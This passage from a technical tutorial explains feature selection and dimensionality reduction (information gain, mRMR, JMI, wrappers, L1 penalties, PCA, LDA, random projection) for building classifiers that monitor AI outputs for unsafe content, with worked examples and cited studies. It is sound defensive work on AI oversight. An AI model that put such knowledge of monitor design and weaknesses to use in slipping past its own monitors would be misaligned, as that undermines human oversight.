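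In *A Comparative Study on Feature Selection in Text Categorization*, Yang and Pedersen (1997) tested five such scores and found information gain and chi-square the most effective. Using information gain to remove up to 98% of the distinct words in Reuters news stories improved the average precision of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a text according to the most similar training examples. Keeping the words that occur in the most documents, which requires no labels, worked about as well.

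Yang and Pedersen found that a score they call "mutual information" did poorly. The score is the logarithm of p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y)) for the single case where the word is present and the text belongs to the category. The term normally refers to the average of this logarithm over all cases, which they list as information gain. Their score gives A 2 bits and B 3.3 bits, and it also gives 3.3 bits to a word that occurs in one unsafe output and nowhere else. They attribute its poor results to this bias towards rare words and to its sensitivity to errors in estimated probabilities.

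Forman's much larger 2003 study compared 12 scores on 229 yes-no tasks, such as picking out the news stories on one topic, with an average of 31 negative examples for each positive one. Forman kept between 10 and 2,000 words and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes. The main measure was the F-measure, the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and precision (the share of flags that are right).

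Bi-normal separation had the best average F-measure with 500 to 1,000 words. It came within 1% of the best score on 65% of the tasks, compared with 40% for information gain. With only 20 to 50 words, information gain and the rate difference did better. Only bi-normal separation and, to a limited extent, information gain did better than keeping all the words.

That is a much smaller benefit than Yang and Pedersen reported, and the difference in classifiers is a likely reason. Irrelevant words affect which texts a nearest-neighbour classifier treats as similar, but an SVM can give them weights close to zero. Filtering features for a regularised linear classifier should therefore save computation more reliably than it improves accuracy.

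In Forman's tests, bi-normal separation's advantage came mostly from a higher true positive rate, although the A and B example might suggest that it came from finding precise features. Bi-normal separation selects many words typical of the negative class. When Forman varied the balance between the two kinds of words, those typical of the positive class improved precision, and those typical of the negative class helped the classifier find more positives. Information gain was the better choice for precision over all tasks, but in the 23 tasks with more than 67 negatives for each positive, bi-normal separation also had better precision.

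Bi-normal separation is worth trying because those 23 tasks are the closest to a monitor's situation, though still not very close. Unsafe outputs may be rarer than 1 in 1,000, and the F-measure doesn't show how many unsafe outputs a classifier catches at a fixed false positive rate. The simplest score, the rate difference, is also still in use. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) uses it to select yes-no features derived from SAE features.

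A builder can also try two filters and keep the one that does better on validation data. This helps most when the two fail on different tasks. In Forman's tests, when information gain missed the best precision, bi-normal separation was the best backup, while chi-square worked no better as a backup than a random ranking.

### Filters that take other features into account

The scores described so far are computed for each feature separately. Forman notes that if a good feature has ten copies, a filter based on such scores selects all ten. In the exclusive-or case, the filter gives both features a score of zero.

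Relief, an algorithm that Kira and Rendell published in 1992, takes the other features into account when scoring each one by comparing similar outputs. The builder picks an output at random and uses all the features to find the most similar output with the same label and the most similar one with the opposite label. Each feature's score rises by the amount its value differs between the picked output and the opposite-label neighbour, and falls by the amount it differs between the picked output and the same-label neighbour. The builder repeats this for many outputs and averages the results.

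We can add a third feature to the bleach example that records whether the user wrote before noon. If every combination of feature values occurs many times, the nearest output with the same label matches on all three features. The nearest output with the opposite label differs in either the question or the answer, but not in the time of day. With ties broken at random, the question and the answer each get an average score of ½, and the time of day gets 0. Relief therefore detects an interaction that no single-feature score can detect.

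Relief doesn't remove duplicate features, since a copy differs between neighbouring outputs exactly when the original does. It also works less well when irrelevant features greatly outnumber useful ones, because the irrelevant features then largely determine which outputs count as similar, and the neighbours become almost random. This is a serious problem for a vector of 15,000 word counts.

Two other filters deal with copies by building up the selection one feature at a time. Minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR) and joint mutual information (JMI) both start with the feature that has the most mutual information with the label. In each later round, the builder scores every remaining candidate X against the features already chosen, X₁ to Xₙ, and adds the candidate with the highest score. With mRMR, the builder subtracts the candidate's average overlap with the chosen features:

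mRMR(X) = I(X;Y) − (1/n) Σ I(X;Xⱼ).

With JMI, the builder pairs the candidate with each chosen feature and adds up the information that the pairs carry about the label:

JMI(X) = Σ I(X,Xⱼ;Y).

### One score behind several filters

These formulas look unrelated, but Brown, Pocock and colleagues (2012), in *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation*, derive both as approximations to the same objective. The objective is to choose features and a classifier that together give the correct training labels the highest possible probability. With enough data, the average negative logarithm of this probability splits into three parts:

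misfit of the classifier + I(discarded features; Y | chosen features) + H(Y | all features).

A classifier's log loss has three parts: the misfit, the information lost with the discarded features, and the uncertainty that remains even with every feature. The misfit measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from the true ones, given the chosen features. The lost information depends on the selection but not on the classifier. Filters reduce this loss of information first and leave the misfit to training. This approach assumes the classifier can use whatever information the selected features contain.

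By the chain rule, adding X to the chosen set S reduces the loss by I(X;Y|S). The best feature to add next is therefore the one with the highest value of

I(X;Y|S) = I(X;Y) − I(X;S) + I(X;S|Y).

This is the two-feature identity with X₁ replaced by the whole set of chosen features. A candidate's score is its relevance, minus its overlap with that set, plus its overlap with that set within each class.

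A builder can't estimate this score reliably once S is large because most combinations of feature values never occur in the data, which is also why Markov blankets are hard to test. When Brown and colleagues applied the exact score to a handwriting task with 6,000 training examples, they could select only 13 features before all remaining candidates looked equally irrelevant.

They therefore assume that the chosen features are independent of one another once the candidate is known, both overall and within each class. The overlap with the set then becomes a sum of overlaps with single features, plus terms that are the same for every candidate and don't affect the ranking. Weights on the two sums give a family of filters:

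score(X) = I(X;Y) − β Σ I(X;Xⱼ) + γ Σ I(X;Xⱼ|Y).

| Filter | β | γ |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by mutual information | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual information feature selection (MIFS) | usually 1 | 0 |
| mRMR | 1/n | 0 |
| JMI | 1/n | 1/n |
| The assumption above, with no others | 1 | 1 |

The factor 1/n matters a great deal. Without it, the overlap sum grows with every feature chosen while the relevance stays the same size, so the filter eventually selects features merely because they differ from the earlier ones. On the handwriting task, MIFS, which omits the factor, had a balanced error (the average of the error rates for the two classes) of 42%, compared with 2.9% for mRMR and 3.5% for JMI.

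### What the third term contributes

Setting γ to zero amounts to assuming that features are independent within each class, and it loses nothing when they are. The two features that each occur in 80% of unsafe and 20% of safe outputs are independent within each class, so the second feature's mRMR score, 0.28 − 0.10 = 0.18 bits, is exactly the information it adds.

In the exclusive-or case, once one feature is in the set, the other has no relevance and no overall overlap with it, but one bit of overlap within the classes. Its mRMR score is 0, the same as for a random number, while its three-term score is 1 bit. A feature that measures the noise in another scores even lower under mRMR. The measure of how technical a reply is had no relevance by itself but correlated strongly with the hazard-word count. Once that count is in the set, the technical measure has a negative mRMR score, so a column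 of random numbers would rank above it.

Something like this seems to have happened when Brown and colleagues tested the filters on MADELON, an artificial data set of 500 features in which the useful ones must be evaluated jointly. mRMR selected 17 features, 14 of them pure noise, and a nearest-neighbour classifier using them had a balanced error of 35.8%. JMI selected 16 features, none of them noise, and the error was 9.5%. Ranking by mutual information alone gave an error of 10.8%, so subtracting the overlap without adding back the overlap within classes was much worse than ignoring overlap.

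MADELON was designed to be an extreme case. On 15 ordinary data sets, JMI ranked best of nine filters on average for accuracy and mRMR ranked second, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Brown and colleagues conclude that the third term "seems to matter less" than keeping overlap in proportion to relevance. They recommend JMI as the best compromise between accuracy and stability, meaning how little the selection changes from one sample of the data to another. None of the 15 data sets is a text collection, and the largest has only 256 features, so these results are weak evidence about word counts or activations.

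The third term is also the hardest to estimate when unsafe examples are scarce, because it depends on how often two features occur together within each class. With 100 unsafe outputs, two independent features that each occur in 5% of them would occur together in 0.25 outputs on average, so one or two coincidences could look like a strong relationship. For extremely small samples, Brown and colleagues suggest starting with the plain mutual information ranking, which was the most stable of the filters they tested.

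### Missed interactions, cost and overfitting

Filters can miss interactions between features, and JMI only partly avoids this problem. In the exclusive-or case, both features have zero relevance in the first round, so JMI can detect the value of one only after the other has been selected for some other reason. JMI also evaluates features only in pairs, so it can miss a pattern that appears only when three are combined. A classifier trained on the selected features cannot recover an interaction that involves a discarded one.

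One advantage of filter methods is that they take little computation, because they don't require training a classifier. Ranking 15,000 features takes 15,000 scores and a sort. Selecting 100 of them with joint mutual information (JMI) takes about 1.5 million pairwise scores, since each round only compares the remaining features with the one most recently selected. Computing each score only requires counting.

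Filters also tend to overfit less. A method that tries many subsets on the same examples is likely to find some that do well by luck. Guyon and Elisseeff argue that ranking may be preferable even when it isn't optimal, because it introduces some bias but may vary much less between samples. They add that, based on results for a similar algorithm, the number of examples ranking needs may grow only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. Doubling the irrelevant features would then add only a fixed number of examples to the requirement.

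This advantage shrinks as the data grow. Brown and colleagues expect embedded methods to generalise better than filters when examples are plentiful. With 100 unsafe outputs and 15,000 words, though, a method that can represent interactions has little evidence to distinguish real interactions from coincidences. A builder who suspects a particular interaction can code the two features as +1 and −1 and add their product to the list before filtering. In the exclusive-or case, even the simplest ranking would then put the product first. Adding every product is rarely practical, since 15,000 words form 112 million pairs.

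Guyon and Elisseeff recommend ranking the features even when the builder plans to use another method, because the ranking gives a baseline for judging whether the extra training runs were worthwhile.

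## Wrapper and embedded methods

A wrapper method, unlike a filter, trains the final classifier on many candidate feature subsets and keeps the subset that performs best on held-out data. An embedded method selects features while training the classifier, so it needs far fewer training runs.

### Forward selection and backward elimination

Even 20 features have about a million subsets, so most wrappers change the subset one feature at a time instead of trying every combination. Forward selection starts with no features:

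1. For each feature not yet in the subset, train the classifier on the subset plus that feature and measure its performance by cross-validation.
2. Add the feature that gave the best result.
3. Repeat until no addition improves the result or the subset reaches the intended size.

Backward elimination starts with all the features. In each round, the builder tries leaving out each feature in turn and removes the one whose absence hurts the classifier's performance least.

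Forward selection evaluates each feature alongside only those already chosen, so it can miss features that are useful only together. In the exclusive-or case, adding either the question's wording or the answer alone leaves the error at 50%, so the search stops without selecting either. Backward elimination starts with both. If the classifier can represent the pattern, removing either feature raises the error from zero to 50%, so the method keeps both.

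Kohavi and John saw this contrast in 1997 on an artificial task with ten yes-no features, where the label is positive if at least three of a particular seven are "yes". A forward search with a decision tree selected no features at all, so the tree always predicted the more common label and was right 77% of the time. A backward search found exactly the seven relevant features, and accuracy rose to 100%. The forward search also succeeded once they let it continue through 29 steps without improvement instead of 5.

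Backward elimination has trouble when the final subset must be very small. For example, suppose the Gaussian features X₁ and X₂ have class means that differ by (2, 2) and a within-class correlation of −0.9, and an independent Gaussian feature X₃ has class means that differ by 3. X₃ is the best single feature, with an error of 6.7% compared with 15.9% for each of the others. Forward selection picks X₃ first, and the best pair that includes it has an error of 3.6%. Backward elimination drops X₃ first and keeps X₁ and X₂, which make about four errors per million. But if the monitor can use only one feature, backward elimination ends with an error of 15.9% because it has already discarded X₃. Guyon and Elisseeff illustrate a similar three-feature case.

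A backward search can also stop too early. On a DNA task with 180 features, Kohavi and John's backward search with a decision tree stopped at 36 features, with an accuracy of 91.2%. Their forward search found 11 features that gave 94.3%.

### Counting the training runs

To choose 10 of 16,000 features by forward selection, the builder evaluates 16,000 candidates in the first round, 15,999 in the second, and so on down to 15,991 in the tenth, for a total of 159,955. With 5-fold cross-validation, that takes 799,775 training runs. At a tenth of a second per run, the search would take about 22 hours. Backward elimination from 16,000 features to 10 would take about 640 million runs, or about two years at the same speed.

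Kohavi and John reported that one run of their decision tree program on the DNA task took about 1.5 minutes on a 1990s workstation, while the backward wrapper around it took 46 hours. After testing all the single removals, the wrapper tried combining the best ones into one larger step, which shortened the search to 3,555 subset evaluations. Removing one feature at a time would have required more than 30,000 evaluations to reach the same 12 features.

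Builders often run a filter first to reduce this computation. If a filter cuts the 16,000 features to 200, choosing 10 of those by forward selection takes 9,775 training runs, or about 16 minutes at a tenth of a second each. Having fewer candidates also reduces the chance that a useless feature does well by luck, but the filter may discard a feature that is useful only in combination with others. Guyon and Elisseeff also suggest selecting features with a linear classifier and then training a more complex classifier on them.

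### Recursive feature elimination

Recursive feature elimination (RFE) starts with the full set of features but trains only one classifier per round. The builder trains a linear classifier, removes the feature whose weight is closest to zero, retrains on the remaining features, and repeats. Going from 16,000 features to 10 takes 15,990 training runs, or about 11 if the builder removes half the remaining features each time. Most writers call RFE an embedded method, because it chooses features by their trained weights instead of comparing how well different subsets perform.

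Guyon and Elisseeff explain that, for a linear SVM, removing the feature with the smallest weight should change the training objective least. This only works if the features have comparable scales. Dividing a word count by 100 makes its weight 100 times larger without changing the information it provides, so builders usually rescale every feature to a standard deviation of 1 first.

Retraining between removals protects features that share information. Suppose two identical features each have a weight of 0.5 and a third feature has a weight of 0.6. A builder who removes the two lowest-weighted features at once loses both copies, even though their combined weight is 1. If the builder removes one copy and retrains, the other copy's weight can rise to 1.

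### The L1 penalty

With an L1 penalty, a single training run both fits the weights and selects the features. Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, give the objective as

minimise over w: C(w) + λ Σ |wᵢ|,

where C(w) is the classifier's loss on the training data, w holds its weights, and λ is a positive number that the builder chooses. A larger λ sets more weights to exactly zero, and the classifier ignores the features with those weights. For linear regression, this method is known as the lasso.

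The L1 penalty can make weights exactly zero because it rises at a constant rate λ as a weight moves away from zero, however small the weight is. If the loss falls more slowly than that, the best weight is zero. For example, suppose the loss for a single weight is ½(w − a)², where a is the best weight without a penalty. With λ = 0.5, the L1 penalty reduces a weight of 2 to 1.5 and a weight of 0.3 to 0. An L2 penalty of ½λw² would reduce them to 1.33 and 0.2. The L2 penalty flattens near zero, so it shrinks weights but rarely removes a feature.

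Builders usually choose λ by cross-validation. Trying 50 values with five folds takes 250 training runs whether there are 200 features or 16,000, though each run takes longer with more features. Guyon and Elisseeff add that embedded methods can make better use of scarce data because they don't need a separate validation set to compare subsets.

### Nearly identical features

If two features are exact copies, the classifier's score depends only on the sum of their weights. Weights of 1 and 0 then have the same L1 penalty as weights of ½ and ½, so both solutions have the same objective value. If the copies differ slightly, L1 tends to keep the one that happens to fit the training sample better.

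For example, suppose two features with a standard deviation of 1 have a correlation of 0.99, half the labels are +1 and half are −1, and the loss is half the mean squared error. The table shows the best weights for two samples in which the features' correlations with the label differ by 0.01. A difference that small could easily arise by chance with 200 examples.

| Correlations of X₁ and X₂ with the label | Weights with L1 | Weights with elastic net |
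|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.50 | 0.41 and 0 | 0.17 and 0.15 |
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 0 and 0.41 | 0.15 and 0.17 |

The elastic net adds an L2 penalty to the L1 penalty:

minimise over w: C(w) + λ₁ Σ |wᵢ| + ½λ₂ Σ wᵢ².

The table uses λ₁ = 0.1 for both methods and λ₂ = 0.5 for the elastic net. The squared term is smaller when the weight is split between the two features, since ½² + ½² is half of 1² + 0². The elastic net therefore keeps both features in both samples, and its L1 term can still remove useless ones.

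The two L1 classifiers in the table would make almost the same predictions, so the change of feature hardly affects accuracy on similar data. But a reviewer who treats the selected features as an explanation of what makes outputs unsafe could reach different conclusions from the two samples. The elastic net keeps both features, which provides some protection if one later stops working, but the monitor has to measure both.

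Stability selection deals with the problem by measuring how often a feature is selected when the sample changes. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, combine repeated subsampling with a selection method such as the lasso. The builder runs the lasso on many random halves of the training examples and keeps the features that have nonzero weights in more than a certain share of the runs. As *High-dimensional regression in practice* (2018) explains, the builder has to choose this cutoff instead of a single λ, and Meinshausen and Bühlmann's theory shows how to set it so that the expected number of wrongly selected features stays below a chosen limit. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) describes a later version by Shah and Samworth that draws the halves in non-overlapping pairs and has stronger guarantees when λ is fixed.

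Stability selection can still lose both of two nearly identical features. If the lasso picks each of them in about half the runs, a cutoff of 60% excludes both, although one or the other was in every run. A builder can avoid this by grouping near-copies and counting how often the lasso selects any member of the group. Guyon and Elisseeff describe a more inclusive rule that keeps every feature selected in any of the subsamples. That rule keeps both near-copies, but it also keeps features selected only once by chance.

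### Selection bias

A cross-validated error rate is too low if the builder used the held-out labels to choose the features. Suppose a builder has 10 unsafe and 10 safe outputs and 16,000 yes-no features whose values come from coin tosses. On average, about 21 of these features will match the label on at least 17 of the 20 outputs. If the builder picks one of them and then cross-validates, the measured error will be at most 15%, but the error on new outputs will be 50%.

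Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, measured this bias on two cancer data sets, using forward selection with a linear classifier. The colon data set covered 2,000 genes in 62 tissue samples, 40 from tumours and 22 normal. When they selected genes on all the samples and then calculated the error by leaving out one sample at a time, the lowest error was 6.5%, with three genes. When they repeated the selection inside each round of a 10-fold cross-validation, the error was about 15% with more than seven genes. For the leukaemia data set, with 72 samples and 7,129 genes, the first method gave an error of zero with three genes and the second gave around 5%.

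They also shuffled the colon labels at random 20 times, so that the genes had no real relationship to the labels, and selected genes with RFE. When they selected the genes first and then tested by leaving out one sample at a time, the average error was close to zero with 128 genes and around 10% with eight. Repeating the selection within cross-validation raised the error to between 40% and 45%. Random guessing that labelled the right proportion of samples as tumours would be wrong 46% of the time.

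The corrected estimates also changed the apparent benefit of selection. On the real labels, the error hardly changed as RFE removed genes until about 64 remained, then rose sharply. RFE made the classifier much smaller but not noticeably more accurate.

The same bias can enter in less obvious ways. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* distinguishes selection on the complete data set from a milder mistake, in which the builder selects candidate subsets on the training data alone but reports the validation score of the best one. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* examines the bias from trying several classifiers and settings and reporting only the lowest cross-validated error. If ten monitors each have a true error of 15% and the builder tests each on a separate set of 100 outputs, the lowest measured error would be about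 9.5% on average.

### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation avoids selection bias by using two loops. The inner loop makes choices and the outer loop measures the results:

1. Split the labelled outputs into five outer parts, keeping outputs from the same prompt together.
2. Set one part aside. Don't use it for filtering, rescaling, selecting features, choosing λ or setting the threshold.
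3. Split the other four parts into inner training and validation sets. For each setting under consideration, such as a value of λ or a number of features, run the whole selection on the inner training sets and measure performance on the inner validation sets.
4. Choose the best setting, then select features and train the classifier again on all four parts. Set the threshold using only these four parts.
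5. Test the resulting monitor on the part set aside in step 2.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with each of the other outer parts set aside, and average the five results.
7. To build the final monitor, repeat steps 3 and 4 on all the labelled outputs.

The average in step 6 estimates how well the whole procedure works, since each outer round may select different features. Ambroise and McLachlan expected the subsets to have at most a few genes in common when there were thousands to choose from. *Enhancing Interpretability of Gene Signatures with Prior Biological Knowledge* combines such subsets into one list by keeping the genes that appear in at least a given number of them. Every labelled example has influenced the combined list, so a classifier built on it needs new data for a fair test.

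Nested cross-validation multiplies the number of training runs a wrapper needs. Forward selection of 10 features from 16,000 takes 799,775 runs in each of the five outer rounds and again for the final monitor, or about 4.8 million in total. Filtering to 200 features first reduces the total to 58,650, but the builder must repeat the filtering in every round, using only that round's training data. Nested cross-validation also doesn't show whether a feature merely identifies the dataset an output came from. Checking that requires testing on datasets not used in training.

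### When a wrapper is worth the cost

The main argument for wrappers is that they can select features by the measure the builder cares about. For a monitor, this could be the share of unsafe outputs caught at a false positive rate of 1%. In the earlier choice between the common feature A and the rare feature B, a wrapper would pick B at that limit, although A had the higher information gain. Kohavi and John point out that a wrapper can just as easily weight some kinds of mistakes more heavily than others, and Bao and colleagues describe one whose score includes how hard the classifier is to evade.

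Wrappers also account for the classifier's weaknesses. In Kohavi and John's 1997 tests of naive Bayes on 14 data sets, a wrapper did significantly better than a version of Relief on six and never did significantly worse. With a decision tree program, the advantage was smaller, and Relief did better on one artificial task.

But a feature set chosen for one classifier may not suit another. On the task where at least three of seven features must be "yes", naive Bayes classified 83.6% of all possible cases correctly with all seven features and 88.3% with any six, so a wrapper around it would drop one. Without that feature, the accuracy of a perceptron, another linear classifier, fell from 100% to 88.3%. On the DNA task, though, forward searches for a decision tree and for naive Bayes each chose 11 of the 180 features, and nine were the same.

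Wrappers can also overfit the validation data, because they compare so many subsets on the same examples. Kohavi and John ran a search on 100 examples with random features and labels, and the estimated accuracy was 26 percentage points too high. The problem was milder on data sets with more than 250 examples, where the estimate was too high by over two standard deviations in 10 of 70 searches. Chance alone would produce about 3.5 errors of that size, counting both overestimates and underestimates. They add that a wrapper may still pick a good subset when its estimates are too high, because the choice depends only on which subset scores best.

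The measure that makes wrappers attractive for a monitor, the true positive rate at a strict false positive limit, is also especially noisy. With 1,000 labelled outputs, 100 of them unsafe, a limit of 1% allows nine false alarms among the safe outputs, so a few unusual safe outputs determine the threshold. Even with a fixed threshold, a true positive rate of 50% measured on 100 unsafe outputs has a standard error of 5 percentage points. A search through 16,000 candidates could easily select features based on differences smaller than that. The builder could use a smoother measure, such as log loss, for most of the search and compare only the last few subsets at the strict limit. Guyon and Elisseeff describe another safeguard, adding fake features made by shuffling the values of real ones. If forward selection starts choosing many fake features, it is probably choosing useless real ones too.

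Wrapper methods need much less computation and have a much lower risk of overfitting when there are few candidates. McKenzie and colleagues in effect used a small wrapper in 2025 when they chose the layer for their probe by cross-validation. A builder deciding which of Gao's three language-model forecasts to keep would compare only eight combinations, which would take 40 training runs with five-fold cross-validation.

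## Dimensionality reduction

A classifier trained with an L1 penalty tends to keep one of two nearly identical features and drop the other. Dimensionality reduction instead replaces both with a weighted sum. Of the main methods, principal component analysis chooses the weights using the variance of the features, linear discriminant analysis also uses the labels, and random projection uses neither.

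### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which outputs differ most from one another and describes each output by its position along them. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, describe the calculation, which has five steps:

1. Subtract from each feature its average over the training set.
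2. Compute the covariance matrix C, with the variance of each feature on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features elsewhere.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C, which are the directions v of length 1 for which Cv = λv. These are the principal components. They are at right angles to one another, and λ is the variance of the data along v.
4. Sort the components by λ and keep the first k. They retain a share (λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d) of the variance, where d is the number of original features.
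5. For each output x, compute k new features vⱼ·(x − μ), where μ holds the averages from step 1.

The first k principal components retain at least as much variance as any other k directions, and they reconstruct the original features at least as accurately, measured by average squared error. PCA doesn't use the labels, and Guyon and Elisseeff see two advantages in this, even when the final task is prediction. Builders often have far more unlabelled text than labelled text, and PCA can use both. A method that ignores the labels is also less likely to overfit them.

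PCA still belongs inside the cross-validation loop. *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task* (2026) and *Detection Without Correction* (2026), a study of probes for hallucination, both fit PCA on the training folds only, so that the test outputs don't influence the components. The builder also has to choose the scale of each feature, because multiplying a feature by 100 multiplies its variance by 10,000, which can make it dominate the first component.

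### High variance without much information

Builders usually discard low-variance directions because, according to *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task*, these often correspond to noise or redundant information. But the calculation doesn't guarantee that a low-variance direction is noise or redundant.

In one example, X₁ is the hazard-word count and X₂ measures how technical a reply is. Their class means differ by (2, 0), and their within-class correlation is 0.9. The difference between the classes adds 1 to the variance of X₁, so the covariance matrix over all outputs has 2 and 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 2.53 and 0.47. The first principal component is 0.86X₁ + 0.51X₂, and the second is 0.51X₁ − 0.86X₂.

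| Input to the classifier | Share of variance | d′ | Error | Unsafe caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 84% | 1.29 | 26% | 15% |
| Second component | 16% | 2.20 | 14% | 45% |
| X₁ alone | – | 2.00 | 15.9% | 37% |
| Both features, or both components | 100% | 4.59 | 1.1% | 99% |

Keeping only the first component would retain 84% of the variance but produce a worse monitor than keeping only the second. Simply dropping X₂, without doing PCA, would also work better than keeping only the first component. Hazard words and technical language rise and fall together, so the direction of greatest variance adds them, while the best classifier subtracts one from the other.

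Keeping both components loses nothing. They are uncorrelated over all the data, as principal components always are, but within each class their correlation is −0.71, so they complement each other. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation beforehand doesn't solve the problem. The first component then retains 82% of the variance but has an error of 34%, while the second has an error of 6.9%.

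A component's variance does not measure how much it contributes to the classification. In 2017, Bhagoji and colleagues trained a linear classifier on images of handwritten digits and found that the first component, which has the highest variance, was by far the most useful because it was closely aligned with the difference between the class means. But many components with very low variance also had large weights.

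### Linear discriminant analysis

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) chooses the weights that best separate the classes. With weights w, the class averages of the sum w·x differ by w·D, and the variance within each class is wᵀSw, where D and S are again the difference in means and the within-class covariance matrix. LDA maximises

(w·D)² / (wᵀSw),

which is d′² for the weighted sum. The solution is w = S⁻¹D or any multiple of it, the same weights as the best classifier for the normally distributed examples. LDA therefore reaches the 1.1% error with a single new feature.

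LDA preserves the separation between class means and discards everything else. With c classes it produces at most c − 1 new features, so an LDA trained on "safe" and "unsafe" labels produces only one, which may not distinguish one kind of harm from another. Like other linear methods, it also fails on exclusive-or, where the class means are identical and D is zero. Because LDA uses the labels, fitting it on all the data before cross-validation causes the same selection bias as choosing features on all the data.

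The harder problem is estimating S. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, S has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and with fewer examples than features the estimate has no inverse. Shrinkage makes the estimate usable by mixing it with a much simpler matrix:

S̃ = (1 − α)S + αs̄I,

where I is the identity matrix, s̄ is the average variance of the features and α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the method ignores correlations and its weights are just D. In the two-feature example that would mean using X₁ alone, with an error of 15.9%.

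In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) found that a shift in the class mean dominated the hallucination signal in three models with about 7 billion parameters. Removing the direction of this shift reduced detection to chance. One-dimensional classifiers still did worse than classifiers using all dimensions, but shrinkage LDA closed about 73% of the gap. They conclude that much of the apparent need for complicated probes comes from the difficulty of estimating covariances. A logistic regression with an L2 penalty reached an AUC of 0.952 and did at least as well as twelve alternative designs. They limit these claims to a controlled setting with paired examples, so the signal may be less simple in ordinary traffic.

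### Random projection

Random projection computes new features with weights drawn at random, without looking at the labels or even at the data. *Time and Memory Trade-off of KV-Cache Compression in Tensor Transformer Decoding* (2025) gives the standard construction. The builder fills a matrix R of k rows and d columns with independent draws from a standard normal distribution and replaces each output x by

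z = Rx / √k.

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that n points can be mapped into fewer dimensions while roughly preserving the distance between every pair (Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev, 2025, *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*).

The normal distribution gives a short proof. For any two outputs, the squared distance after projection equals the original on average, and the probability that it is off by more than a fraction ε is at most 2exp(−k(ε²/4 − ε³/6)). There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so adding up these probabilities shows that the chance of any pair being off by more than ε is at most δ if

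k ≥ ln(n(n − 1)/δ) / (ε²/4 − ε³/6).

For 1,000 outputs, a tolerance of 20% and a 5% chance of failure, this gives k = 1,940. Doubling the number of outputs adds only 160 dimensions, and loosening the tolerance to 50% reduces k to 404. The number of original features doesn't appear in the formula, so 1,940 dimensions are enough whether each output starts with 4,096 numbers or 4 million. For one layer's activations, with 4,096 numbers, a 20% tolerance therefore only roughly halves the number of dimensions.

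Roughly preserving distances doesn't ensure that the classes stay separable. In the two-feature example, the average squared distance between two outputs is 6, and the second principal component contributes only 0.94 of that 6. A tolerance of 20% allows errors of up to 1.2, which is more than the contribution of this component, the more informative of the two. Projecting onto one random direction gives an average classification error of about 24%, which is poor but slightly better than the 26% from the first principal component.

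A related guarantee bounds the error in inner products, including the score w·x that a linear probe computes. *Time and Memory Trade-off of KV-Cache Compression in Tensor Transformer Decoding* defines it as an error of at most ε times the product of the lengths of w and x. If x is nearly perpendicular to w, the score is small compared with that product, and the permitted error can be larger than the score.

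### Combining correlated features or dropping them

Suppose a builder has n features that each separate the class means by 2 standard deviations, and every pair has a within-class correlation of r. Averaging them leaves the difference between the classes at 2 and changes the within-class variance from 1 to

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The standard deviation falls by a factor of √n when r is zero, as Guyon and Elisseeff note, but the variance never falls below r when r is positive. The table gives the error of a classifier that uses the average.

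| Features averaged | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 10.3% | 14.9% |
| 16 | 0.003% | 8.5% | 14.7% |

Dropping 15 of 16 features would be an expensive mistake at r = 0 and would hardly matter at r = 0.9.

Equal weights can also increase error. The plain average of the hazard-word count and the technical measure has an error of 30%, about twice that of the hazard-word count alone. PCA's first component weights the two features 0.86 and 0.51, so it also gives the technical measure too much weight, though less than the plain average does.

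Combining features still requires measuring all of them, so Guyon and Elisseeff recommend selecting original features when measurements are expensive to make, store or process. When measurements are inexpensive, as with activations, they recommend considering other kinds of reduction.

Combined features are also harder to interpret. A principal component of word counts may have 15,000 nonzero weights, some positive and some negative. Sparse PCA forces most of these weights to zero, so that each component depends on only a few features, but it retains somewhat less variance.

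### Reduced activations and embeddings in practice

A linear probe on principal components is still a linear probe on the full activation. If the columns of V are the k components and u holds the probe's weights on them, the score before the final squeezing step is

u·Vᵀ(x − μ) + b = (Vu)·x + a constant.

The builder can therefore store the single vector Vu and skip PCA when the monitor runs. PCA restricts the probe's weight vector to combinations of the k components. An L2 penalty has a similar but more gradual effect, because it discourages the large weights a probe needs to make much use of low-variance directions. This suggests that PCA should make little difference to a probe that already has an L2 penalty.

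Recent results mostly agree that the number of PCA components has little effect on performance. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports nearly identical performance with 100 components and without PCA, and no meaningful gain from using more than 100. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tried 4, 8, 16, 32, 48 and 64 components. For each prediction target, accuracy at the best layer varied by at most 5 percentage points. This variation is small enough to show that the study's conclusions don't depend on its choice of 16 components, but a 5-point difference could matter a great deal for a monitor.

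*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) found that using the first 64 components instead of the full activation changed the AUC by less than one percentage point. The probe in this comparison used the difference between the class means as its weights. Such a probe gives low-variance components small weights even if they are informative, because two classes can't be far apart in a direction where all the data lie close together. Its AUC would therefore barely change even if the discarded components held information that LDA or logistic regression could use. The paper uses this comparison to justify restricting its other probes to 64 components, but also reports that doing so made their training more stable without materially affecting performance.

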